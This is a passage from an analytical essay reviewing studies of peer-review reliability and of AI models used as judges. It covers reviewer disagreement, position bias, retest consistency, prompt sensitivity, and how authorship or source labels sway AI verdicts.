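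In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful but think there is a limit. They compare reviewers to a thermometer. A doctor can still use one if two readings of the same patient differ by 0.3 °C, but not if they differ by 3 °C, however good the reason for the difference. Their data include 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in a subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, as one would expect if experts notice different things. But the researchers could not identify the source of most of the variation in disagreement, so it could be useful disagreement or noise.

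Disagreement is easier to defend between individual reviewers than between committees. A committee is supposed to collect different views and combine them. If it did this well, two committees with similar mixes of expertise should usually reach the same decision, even when their members disagreed. At NeurIPS they often didn't. For example, an expert on one committee might find a false proof while the other committee, unaware of it, accepts the paper. In an ordinary year, only one committee reviews each paper.

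Cortes and Lawrence give a different reason not to aim for consistency alone. If committees will make mistakes anyway, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that no type of paper is rejected everywhere. They searched for all 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680, of which other conferences and journals had published 427. An unlucky author can try again with new reviewers, but this helps much less if every venue uses the same AI reviewer.

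### Committees of one model

Conferences have begun to use AI reviewers. AAAI, a general AI conference, produced AI reviews alongside human reviews for all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI committees would be more consistent than the human committees at NeurIPS.

The researchers used four older models, OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash. Each model reviewed papers using a detailed rubric, then compared pairs of papers and their reviews. The researchers combined up to 20,000 comparisons into a ranking, using a rating system similar to the one for chess players, and counted the top quarter of papers as accepted. They ran each model twice to see how often its decisions changed, and compared the decisions of different models.

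Two runs of the same model disagreed less often than the human committees had, and models from the same company also agreed well. Models from different companies agreed less. Some of those pairs still disagreed less often than the human committees, but others disagreed on more than the 37.5% of papers expected from random decisions at a 25% acceptance rate.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI can provide a more reliable signal of quality than human review. But running one model twice measures test-retest reliability, while the NeurIPS experiments compared different people. The closest AI equivalent is comparing two models from different companies, and those results were mixed. The human equivalent of the same-model test would be to have the same reviewers judge the same papers again after forgetting them. Noise could also average out more in the AI rankings, since each paper was in about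 15 comparisons if the models used the full number on the study's test set.

### Similar reviews as a fault

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, see the similarity of AI reviews as a reason not to use them. They analysed all 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, 21% of which a detector had labelled AI-generated. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then measured how close the reviews were. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, slightly more than the 0.467 for the rest.

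The difference was larger when they had AI systems review 60 of the papers from scratch:

| Reviews compared | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

Whether reviews of the same paper should be similar depends on their purpose. An author waiting for a decision doesn't want it to depend on luck, so consistency is a merit. An editor looking for flaws gains little from a second review that repeats the first. Zhao and colleagues are concerned with consistent decisions, and Baumann and colleagues with finding flaws.

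Similar reviews of different papers are bad for both purposes, because they suggest that the reviewer is responding too little to each paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. This comparison is harsh on Claude, because the human reviews came from many people, and anyone who reviewed 60 papers would probably repeat some questions too.

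AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If 0.49 and 0.34 are the reliabilities of a single AI reviewer and a single human reviewer, the correlation between AI and human scores could be at most √(0.49 × 0.34), or about 0.41. The actual correlation is well below that, which suggests that much of the agreement among AI reviewers comes from something human reviewers don't share. Averaging the scores of more AI reviewers would not remove it.

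### Leniency and prompts

AI reviewers also gave much higher scores than human reviewers. For the same set of papers, GPT-5.1 gave an average of 7.3 and Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. Zhao and colleagues treat 5 as the borderline score for earlier ICLR conferences. By that standard, GPT-5.1 would probably reject few papers. A conference could correct for this by accepting only the highest-scoring papers. But an author who asks for a review of one paper, or a journal that judges papers as they arrive, would need to know how lenient the reviewer is.

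Changing the prompt can turn a lenient AI reviewer into a harsh one. In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) had an open OpenAI model review 1,963 ICLR submissions in several roles. About 55% of these papers had not been accepted, so a reviewer would be right 55% of the time by rejecting everything and 45% of the time by accepting everything. The model was right 53.6% of the time in the "critical" role and 46.8% in the "permissive" role. In both roles, it was largely following a general inclination to reject or accept instead of judging the papers.

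Combining all the roles worked much better. An AI area chair that read every review and checked the claims in them matched the conference's decision on 81.8% of papers, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. But the human reviewers had an advantage, because they had helped make the decisions that Sahu and colleagues used as the right answers. Those decisions are also an unreliable standard, since another committee would decide differently on many papers.

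### Experts assess the reviews

Researchers can assess the quality of the criticisms in a review instead of comparing verdicts. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours assessing 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could read the papers' supplementary files and code.

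The scientists judged whether a criticism was correct. If it was, they judged whether it mattered, and then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combination of these criteria, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer, and all three models scored higher than the lowest-rated reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

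Kim and colleagues probably helped the AI reviewers by telling them to make at most five criticisms and to support each with quotations. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, including minor corrections that lowered the reviewer's score even though an author might welcome them. A fairer test would ask human reviewers for their five most important criticisms in the same format. All 82 papers were also eventually published, so the study can't show how well AI reviewers identify papers that should never be published.

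The study is also the best evidence on whether different reviewers notice different things. Two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The limit of five criticisms may have raised the AI figure by leading every model to pick the most obvious problems. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had made. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel could therefore produce new criticisms, but a second would add fewer.

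Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. The models often lacked knowledge of the accepted methods in a small field, lost track of information spread across long papers and several files, and treated minor problems as serious. A reviewer that exaggerates minor problems can still be lenient in its scores.

### What later events can show

Citation counts are one later check on a reviewer's judgment, and the easiest to collect. Seven years after the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers would not dominate. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could find, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

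Part of this difference arises because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores. If scores are normally distributed and have the same relationship with citations throughout, and the conference accepts exactly the top quarter, then a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies one of about 0.15 among accepted papers. The actual correlation of 0.05 is about two standard errors lower, which is only moderate evidence that reviewers are worse at judging strong papers. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better, with a correlation of 0.25, perhaps because clear papers are easier to review and to use.

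Results from medical journals conflict. The general medicine journal's decisions correctly sorted 71% of papers by whether their later impact was high or low, even though its reviewers agreed poorly with each other. At the German journal, reviewers' recommendations were not associated with citations.

AI systems can be designed to predict citations directly. Zhao and colleagues searched for a rubric whose scores would predict how many influential citations a paper received within a year. The best rubric's predictions were off by about 2 citations on average. Predictions from human reviewers' scores were off by nearly 5, hardly better than the 5.3 reported for predicting the average for every paper. But Zhao and colleagues also report an average of 2.07 citations per paper, and predicting that average for every paper can't produce a mean error above twice the average, or about 4.1. The reported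 errors may therefore come from a different citation count or an unusual set of papers.

Even a perfect forecast of citations would measure attention rather than quality. A paper in a crowded field can collect more citations than a better one in a small field, and researchers sometimes cite papers to criticise them. Acceptance at a famous conference also brings readers, so citations partly reflect the acceptance decision they are supposed to test.

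Replication is a stronger check on whether a result is true. If another laboratory carefully repeats an experiment and gets a different result, reviewers who trusted the original may have been wrong, even if they had no way of knowing. But trivial results can also replicate, so replication can't settle disagreements about a result's importance, such as some of those at NeurIPS. It is also expensive, and researchers are more likely to attempt it for results that already interest them. Retraction, when a journal withdraws a paper, can reveal fraud or a serious error that reviewers missed. But a paper that hasn't been retracted isn't necessarily sound, since it may never have been checked.

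Fiction and pictures have rough equivalents of citations, such as reprints and exhibitions, but nothing like replication. A historian can correct a date in a novel and an editor can find a contradiction in its plot, but no experiment can show that the novel was dull.

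## Experiments that repeat the question or swap the order

Researchers can ask an AI judge the same question many times and get a fresh opinion each time, which they can't do with a human reviewer. In the basic experiment, they keep the work, the prompt, the model and its settings the same and run the judge several times, so any differences between the verdicts are random. If the judge compares pairs, they then swap the order of the two works and run it again. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines three properties: whether a judge repeats its verdict when the order is fixed, whether it keeps the verdict after a swap, and whether the verdicts that change favour one position.

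Researchers need to both repeat the question and swap the order. A judge that always picks the first story will give the same verdict each time the question is repeated, so repetition alone won't reveal its bias. But a verdict that changes after a single swap may have changed by chance, so researchers also need to know how often verdicts change when the order stays the same.

### Two studies of the same benchmark

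Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three models each judge 761 pairs of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench three times. The models could prefer either conversation or call a tie. Krippendorff's alpha across each model's three runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the pairs.

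Norman and colleagues found much steadier judges on the same benchmark. Their study covered 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. They retested 17 of the judges, running each three to five times. The retest figures on MT-Bench averaged 0.94, and 15 of the 17 were above 0.9.

Part of the difference comes from the statistic used. Norman and colleagues describe their retest figures as Krippendorff's alpha, but the numbers look like raw agreement. They also report that a single run of MiniMax M2.7 matched the majority of its three runs 94.3% of the time, which means two runs disagree on about 11.4% of pairs, for a raw agreement of 0.886. The reported retest figure is 0.888, whereas alpha would be around 0.8 if all disagreements counted equally. The other judges' figures fit raw agreement about as well. In the earlier study, Qwen 3 gave identical verdicts on 61% of pairs, so its raw agreement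 between two runs was at most 0.74. That figure, rather than 0.56, is the one to compare with 0.94.

The settings probably explain much of the remaining difference between the two studies' results. Haldar and Hockenmaier used a temperature of 0.6, and two of their models reason at length before answering. Norman and colleagues used temperature 0 and switched off or limited the reasoning. They also tested different models, most of them newer.

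Some tasks produce steady verdicts at similar temperatures, so temperature can't be the whole explanation. Qwen 3's alpha was 0.79 when it only had to decide whether a summary was consistent with its source article. In *ListQA* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored lists of facts five times at temperature 0.7 and gave 86 to 90% of them identical scores every time. Checking facts seems to be easier to repeat consistently than choosing the better of two open-ended answers, which is closer to judging stories.

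### Steady judges that follow the order

Norman and colleagues draw attention to two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that combined retest figures above 0.95 with strong position bias. Comparing repeated runs with swapped ones shows where the changed verdicts came from. The second column below treats the retest figures as raw agreement:

| Judge | Two runs disagree | Verdict changes after a swap | Reported position bias |
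|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.8% | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.2% | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 11.2% | 18.1% | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 3.8% | 0.004 |

Qwen and MiniMax changed their verdicts about equally often after the order was swapped, but for different reasons. Qwen almost never changed its verdict when the order stayed the same. Most of MiniMax's changes would probably have happened without a swap, and they didn't favour either position much. Opus 4.6 changed its verdict no more often after a swap than between identical runs.

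The last column is harder to interpret. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the first position. Without ties, a judge that changes its verdict on 18.9% of pairs can have a position bias of at most half that rate, or 0.095. The reported bias is 0.192, about twice the maximum, so ties or a different formula must explain at least part of the gap. The swap rates are safer evidence, and they still show that Qwen's verdicts depend on order despite its near-perfect retest.

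### How much of the kappa gap is chance

In the same study, the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench averaged 38.6 points. Correcting for chance explains less than half of that gap. If two verdicts are equally common, the judges' average agreement of 83% gives a kappa of 0.66, which is a gap of 17 points.

The other 22 points probably come from the human ties, which appear to be included only in the kappa calculation. Suppose people call 20% of pairs ties and an AI judge never does. If the judge matches people on 83% of the remaining pairs, it matches them on 0.8 × 0.83, or 66%, of all pairs. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is (0.66 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.44, which is also the average kappa in the study.

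Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement of about one third, which assumes three equally common verdicts. But 83% agreement would then give a kappa of about 0.75, a gap of only 8 points. Their results on RewardBench, where people always preferred one of the two answers, also point to ties as the main cause. Average agreement there was 91%, so chance alone should produce a gap of about 9 points, and the reported gap is 10. The low kappa on MT-Bench therefore seems to reflect mainly a real weakness in how AI judges treat pairs that people consider equal, rather than agreement by luck.

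### What a retest measures at temperature zero

A judge at temperature 0 returns its most likely verdict nearly every time, so repeating the question reveals almost nothing about how uncertain the judgment was. The few remaining differences come from the computers that run the model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) lists causes such as grouping requests into batches and rounding numbers.

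*LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-scoring audit, found that using temperature 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for 38 to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the judge. Yet Norman and colleagues recommend checking a judge with at least three runs at temperature 0. This check usefully shows whether other people can reproduce a result, but it hides most of the judge's uncertainty.

A judge that almost always repeats its own scores can still disagree with other judges, including people. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in three runs at temperature 0 for 94% of items, but the alpha between it and a second judge was only 0.63. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each, a fifth of them answers to writing tasks. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score in every run for 97% of the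 answers, but its scores correlated with the average human rating at only 0.28. Qwen2.5-7B was less repeatable, at 92%, but its correlation with the human ratings was slightly higher, at 0.34.

Raising the temperature makes individual scores less stable but doesn't necessarily make a ranking less accurate. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the average standard deviation of five scores for the same chatbot reply rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The mean scores correlated with the replies' true levels at about 0.88 at every temperature. However, the replies came from three widely separated levels, so they were easy to rank.

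Some developers choose a temperature because it makes the scores stable, but stability doesn't show that the scores are any better. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) describes an automatic creativity scorer whose developers ran each judgment five times at several temperatures and chose 0.2 for its lower variance. Haldar and Hockenmaier instead tested accuracy at checking summaries. They conclude that turning off random sampling hurts performance, but the loss compared with a single ordinary run was only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the usual variation between runs. A majority vote over three runs improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

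Even at a higher temperature, retesting a machine differs from retesting a person. People who rate the same songs a week apart may remember their first ratings, which raises agreement. They may also be in a different mood or have changed their minds, which lowers it. An AI judge normally has no mood or memory of the earlier run, and it receives the same input each time. Its runs are repeated draws from the same probabilities, and enough runs give a good estimate of them. A retest figure of 0.95 for a model therefore doesn't show that the model is steadier than the listeners in the voice study, whose two sessions correlated at 0.49. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that the usual benchmarks contain no repeat ratings by the same person, so those benchmarks provide no human retest figure for comparison.

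Repeated runs are also easy to confuse with swapped ones. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that task. Half of the tasks had rates of about 5% or less, and a few had rates close to 50%. But every run also randomised the order of the answers, so the 13.6% mixes random noise with position bias. The inconsistency that remained at temperature 0 may also mix the two. Only five of the tasks involved writing or role-play, and all the pairs were deliberately close in quality.

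### Swapping stories, jokes and videos

The few swap experiments on creative work found large effects. In Lech Mazur's (2026) benchmark, AI judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model changed its verdict in 45% of the pairs with decisive verdicts, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict in half the pairs, so the 66% rate implies that GPT-5.4 tended to prefer one position. In Norman and colleagues' tests on general chatbot answers, GPT-5.4 changed its verdict after only 11% of swaps.

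Two versions of one story are close in quality by design, so many of these judges may have been breaking ties. A writer who asks an AI judge which of two drafts is better will often have the same problem, because the drafts will be just as close.

*MEDit-Bench* (2026) had AI judges compare a person's edit of a narrative video with an AI system's edit. The person's edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. If both figures cover the same pairs, the order changed the verdict on at least 35% of them, even though repeated runs in one order were highly consistent. Averaging the two orders cancels the advantage of position and gives a win rate of 37.9%, which may still be wrong for other reasons. To compare the judges with human viewers, the researchers always put the person's edit first and took the majority of three runs, which can't remove a bias that affects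 every run.

In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), AI judges ranked five texts that were written to different levels of humour and listed in random order. An unbiased judge would put the first text listed in last place about 20% of the time. Llama 70B put it there 39% of the time and Qwen 72B 67%, so being listed first was a disadvantage.

Results for other kinds of text vary too. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test in several languages, twelve judges kept their verdicts after a swap in 65% of comparisons on average. They chose the first position in both orders 15% of the time and the second position 4% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second position when comparing news summaries. It was inconsistent on 908 pairs, choosing whichever summary came second both times in 794 of them and whichever came first both times in one.

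| What the judges compared | Source | Verdicts that changed after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot answers | Norman and colleagues | 10% (average of 17 judges) |
| Answers with known correctness | Norman and colleagues | 17% (average of 17 judges) |
| Responses in several languages | *PRIMEAPE* | 35% (average of 12 judges) |
| Edits of a narrative video | *MEDit-Bench* | At least 35% |
| Edited versions of one story | Lech Mazur | 45% (median judge, decisive pairs) |

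The table shows that a low rate on general answers doesn't guarantee a low rate on stories. It doesn't prove that creative work makes judges less consistent, because the judges and the closeness of the pairs differ from row to row. Most of the judges named in these experiments date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

The same judge can favour opposite positions on different tasks. In Brocai and Becker's experiment, when swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model had favoured the first text in 97% of cases for readability but only 3% for student essays. Running every pair in both orders is therefore safer than giving every second-placed text a fixed bonus, which would correct the bias for readability but worsen it for student essays.

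A judge whose verdict changes with the order may still have noticed real differences between the works. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a piece of machine learning research and a version with a planted flaw. They often chose the sound version in only one of the two orders. Another AI model then checked the explanations for those correct choices. More than 86% of the explanations from the more capable models identified the planted flaw, as did 92% of those from Claude Opus 4.6. So the models could usually find the flaw, but whether it decided their verdict still depended on the order.

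### Changing the wording of the prompt

Repeating a question in slightly different words is a stricter test than repeating it exactly. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at temperature 0 on four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms.

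Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of students from the difficulty of exam questions. Here the works take the place of students and the prompt versions take the place of questions. The theory assumes that each work has a hidden quality θ:

probability of a score of k or more = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the value of θ at which the judge has an even chance of giving a score of k or more, and a sets how sharply that probability rises around b. Each prompt version has its own values of a and b, but a work's θ is the same across versions. θ is whatever the judge's scores reflect about a work, which may not be what people mean by quality.

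Choi and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording by calculating how widely estimated quality varied among works that received the same score, then comparing that spread across the four prompts. The measure is 0 if the spread never changes, and they count anything below 0.1 as acceptable. Most values for texts (summaries, dialogue and chatbot answers) were below 0.3. Values for images ranged from 0.16 to 1.32, and those for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 1.0 or more on every image task. The judges rated how well AI-generated or AI-edited pictures followed instructions and how good they looked. This is closer to judging art than rating summaries is, but it doesn't cover artistic merit.

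The measure does not detect a uniform shift in scores. If a new wording lowered every score by one point, the same works would still share a score, and the spread would stay the same. A judge could therefore become harsher and still pass this test.

The image judges also had the highest marginal reliability, between 0.80 and 0.96. This is the share of variation in estimated quality that does not come from uncertainty in the estimates. Yet their scores had almost no correlation with human scores, while the correlations for texts were 0.2 to 0.5. The image judges seem to have consistently measured something other than what people were rating.

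Some of that high reliability may come from the scale, since the image judges had eleven possible scores and the text judges had at most five. Marginal reliability on three dialogue scales ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 and rose to at least 0.90 when Choi and colleagues expanded the scales from three points to five. Detailed instructions improved consistency across wordings more than they improved marginal reliability.

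### Circular preferences

A circular preference, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, may just be noise, since tossing a coin for each pair would produce one a quarter of the time. But a judge can also produce one by following a consistent rule. Suppose it prefers whichever story wins on more of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot | A | B | C |
| Prose | B | C | A |
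| Originality | C | A | B |

Suppose a judge compares stories two at a time and picks the one that wins on at least two of plot, prose and originality. If A beats B on plot and originality, B beats C on plot and prose, and C beats A on prose and originality, the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in the eighteenth century, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) connects circular AI judgments to that tradition. Repeating the comparisons won't remove the circle, because the rule produces the same verdicts every time.

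Pokharel and colleagues cite research that found frequent contradictions in AI judges' preferences, but the rate depends on what researchers count as a contradiction. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes contradictions that involve ties, such as calling A equal to B and B equal to C but not A equal to C. Brocai and Becker, who counted a verdict that changed after a swap as a tie, found practically no true circles (A over B, B over C and C over A) for any of their six judges. Between 4 and 29% of triads had two ties and a preference. That pattern can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. It also closely tracked the rate of changed verdicts, with a correlation of 0.93, so counting it added little to the swap test.

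*TrustJudge* also describes cases where a judge gives one answer a lower score than another but picks it in a direct comparison. An editor who used such a judge to shortlist stories by score and then compare the finalists could discard the story that would have won.

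## Experiments that change the framing and keep the work

A test of framing invariance changes how a story is presented, leaves its words alone, and compares the judge's verdicts before and after. It exposes an error only if a good judge would have ignored the change. Reading a story second doesn't make it better, so a judge whose verdict depends on the order of two stories has made a mistake. Other changes are harder to assess, such as telling the judge that a famous novelist or a machine wrote the story.

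| What changes | Why a judge should ignore it | When a new verdict could be right |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name | The words are the same | The name changes what the text means, or reveals that the author copied it |
| "Human" or "AI" label | The words are the same | The user values the story as a person's achievement or testimony |
| Prestige, such as a prize | It is someone else's verdict | The user wants a forecast of how critics will respond |
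| Wording of the question | Both wordings ask the same thing | The wordings ask different things |
| Stated purpose | It has no bearing on quality, such as the writer's need for money | It changes the standard, such as a story for six-year-olds |

Purpose is the only item on the list that a judge should usually take into account. A judge that gives a story the same score for a children's anthology as for a horror magazine has ignored the purpose it was given.

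### Wine from New Jersey

People's enjoyment depends partly on what they think they are judging. Ashton (2014), in *Nothing Good Ever Came from New Jersey*, ran three blind tastings of red wines from New Jersey and California. In two, the tasters knew only the colour of the wine, and neither wine club members nor experienced professionals enjoyed one state's wines measurably more than the other's. In the third, Ashton told the tasters that some of the wines came from New Jersey, but not which ones. Tasters then rated a wine lower when they believed it was from New Jersey than when they believed it was from California, wherever it really came from.

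Ashton's tasters seem to have formed their own beliefs about where the wines came from, although *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) summarises this as if Ashton had told them a false origin. Some tasters may have guessed New Jersey because they disliked the wine, in which case the belief didn't cause the low rating. Assigning labels at random rules this out, because the label then can't depend on how the wine tastes.

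Even with the label hidden, other things can influence a wine's rating. Bodington notes that the forms at the California State Fair, where Hodgson tested the judges, list each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and sugar. In another experiment, with more than 3,000 novices, the colour of the light and the music in the room affected the ratings. Taking an author's name off a story has similar limits, since a judge may recognise the style.

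### One anecdote in thirty styles

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did assign the labels. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one dull anecdote in 99 ways. A man on a bus quarrels with another passenger, and later a friend gives him advice about his clothes. Haverals and Martin took 30 of the versions in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a dream and a telegram. For each style, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version and a short instruction, and had it write its own version.

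The judges saw Queneau's version and GPT-4's side by side and chose the one that better matched the style, which isn't quite the same as choosing the better text. The 556 human judges each compared five pairs. One group saw no labels, another saw true labels, and a third saw the two labels swapped. The 13 AI models judged every pair three times under each of these conditions.

This table shows how often the judges chose the version that AI had written. Its last row comes from a follow-up experiment:

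| | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Reversed minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 AI judges, texts by 14 models | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

Without labels, the AI judges split almost evenly between Queneau's version and GPT-4's. They chose GPT-4's version less than a third of the time when the labels were true, and nearly two-thirds of the time when the labels were reversed. The last column measures two changes at once, because reversing the labels removes the human label from Queneau's text and adds it to GPT-4's.

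All 13 models leaned further towards the human label than people did on average. The effect was weakest in Llama 4 Maverick and strongest in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is the oldest model; the other twelve date from 2024 or 2025. Part of the gap may arise because people can overlook a label, while a model processes every word of its prompt. But people took about 90 seconds to decide with labels and 116 without, which suggests that many noticed the labels and used them as a shortcut.

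### Queneau's name or the human label

The labels in the main experiment were lopsided. One read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and the other "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Queneau is a celebrated author, so his name carries prestige, but it is also evidence of a sort because the styles come from his own book. A judge who is unsure what "Noble" style should sound like might sensibly defer to him.

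Haverals and Martin therefore tried other labels on the AI judges. One pair was "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", which gives the prestige to the machine. Another was just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The preference for the human label stayed about as strong with both pairs. It also persisted when they repeated the symmetrical version at temperature 0, so random sampling doesn't explain it. But they didn't try the new labels on people, so the 13.7 points may partly reflect respect for Queneau, although 69% of the participants said they didn't know the book.

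Something peculiar to GPT-4's prose might also have made judges suspicious once they knew its source. To check, Haverals and Martin had 14 models (the original 13 and GPT-4) each write in all 30 styles, and then had every model compare every AI version with Queneau's. This produced 17,596 usable verdicts at temperature 0. The shift was smaller, at 25.8 points, but every judge showed it. Across the 196 combinations of judge and writer, it ranged from 70 points in favour of the human label to about 7 points against it.

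In this follow-up, each model judged the same pair of texts under true and reversed labels, which gives a direct count of changed verdicts. Reversing the labels changed the verdict on 32.5% of pairs. The net shift towards the text labelled as human-written was 25.8 points, so about nine in ten of the changes went in that direction. If one text in each pair matched the style better regardless of who wrote it, then by the f/2 bound at least 16% of the verdicts across the two sets of labels were wrong.

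### Reasons that follow the label

The AI judges' explanations also changed with the labels. One comparison paired Queneau's Cockney version, which is full of phonetic spelling, with a milder one by Llama 4 Maverick. With true labels, GPT-4o mini chose Queneau's text as "a vibrant and lively representation of Cockney speech". With the labels reversed, it rejected the same text as "overly exaggerated and difficult to follow". In the main experiment, the AI judges chose GPT-4's Cockney version in 9 of 39 runs with true labels and 35 of 39 with reversed labels, while people's choices shifted by only 12 percentage points.

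To find out how common this was, Haverals and Martin had three language models code 5,846 pairs of explanations without seeing the labels. The coders recorded which criteria each explanation used and which text each criterion favoured. When a judge's explanations under both sets of labels discussed whether the texts obeyed a formal rule, the argument switched to the other text 30% of the time. The rate was about the same for vocabulary and fit with the genre, but 13% for originality and 9% for clarity.

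These explanations came after the choice, so they may be justifications rather than causes. The coding is consistent with this, since at least one criterion changed sides in 96% of cases where the verdict changed, but in only about 1% of cases where it stayed the same. An editor who reads an AI judge's reasons to check its verdict may therefore learn little, because the judge can produce equally fluent reasons for the opposite choice.

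One of the thirty styles, the lipogram, comes close to having a right answer, because the text must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation never uses it, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The AI judges still chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with true labels, and falsely labeling it as human made this wrong choice about twice as common, at 23 of 36 runs. GPT-4o mini even praised GPT-4's version for "effectively omitting the letter 'e'".

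People's choices shifted in the opposite direction on the lipogram. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose the version that broke the rule, and with reversed labels only 6 of 33 did. Haverals and Martin take this as a sign that people kept applying the rule. But the groups are so small that chance could explain much of the difference, and the result with true labels suggests that many people never checked for the letter.

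Haverals and Martin suggest two causes: models have absorbed a lot of text in which people disparage machine writing, and training on human preferences teaches models to defer to people. Both are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either.

### Labels on opinions

Labels also affect judgments outside literature, though the labels that matter can differ. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns, health care and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated how far they agreed with each statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no information about the source, and the others attributed the statement to a person, a person from a particular country, or an AI model.

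When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and judge. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered average agreement for all four models, and most for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's average fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China.

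DeepSeek's explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 scored a statement in favour of universal public health care 95% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA". Its explanation was that the statement didn't fit the American system. In both cases the models appear to have judged how likely such a person would be to hold the view, rather than the argument itself. Germani and Spitale therefore describe the effect as a shortcut based on expectations about nationality rather than as hostility to Chinese people. With either cause, a user who asked for an assessment of the argument would get a badly misleading score.

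Labelling the source as an AI model changed average agreement here by less than one point compared with no label, and for OpenAI's o3-mini the change was an increase. This is compatible with the 34-point shift in the Queneau experiment, which measured choices between versions rather than average scores. If a judge would score two versions of an anecdote within half a point of each other, a label that lowers a text's score by half a point would hardly change its average but could reverse most of the choices between the two. The Queneau experiment also tested literary style rather than agreement with an opinion, and people more often doubt that machines can do well at style.

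In *LLM judgement*, the University of Zurich's press release about the research, Spitale concludes that language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges". The experiment supports the more modest precaution of removing the source before asking for a judgment.

### Whether authorship may count

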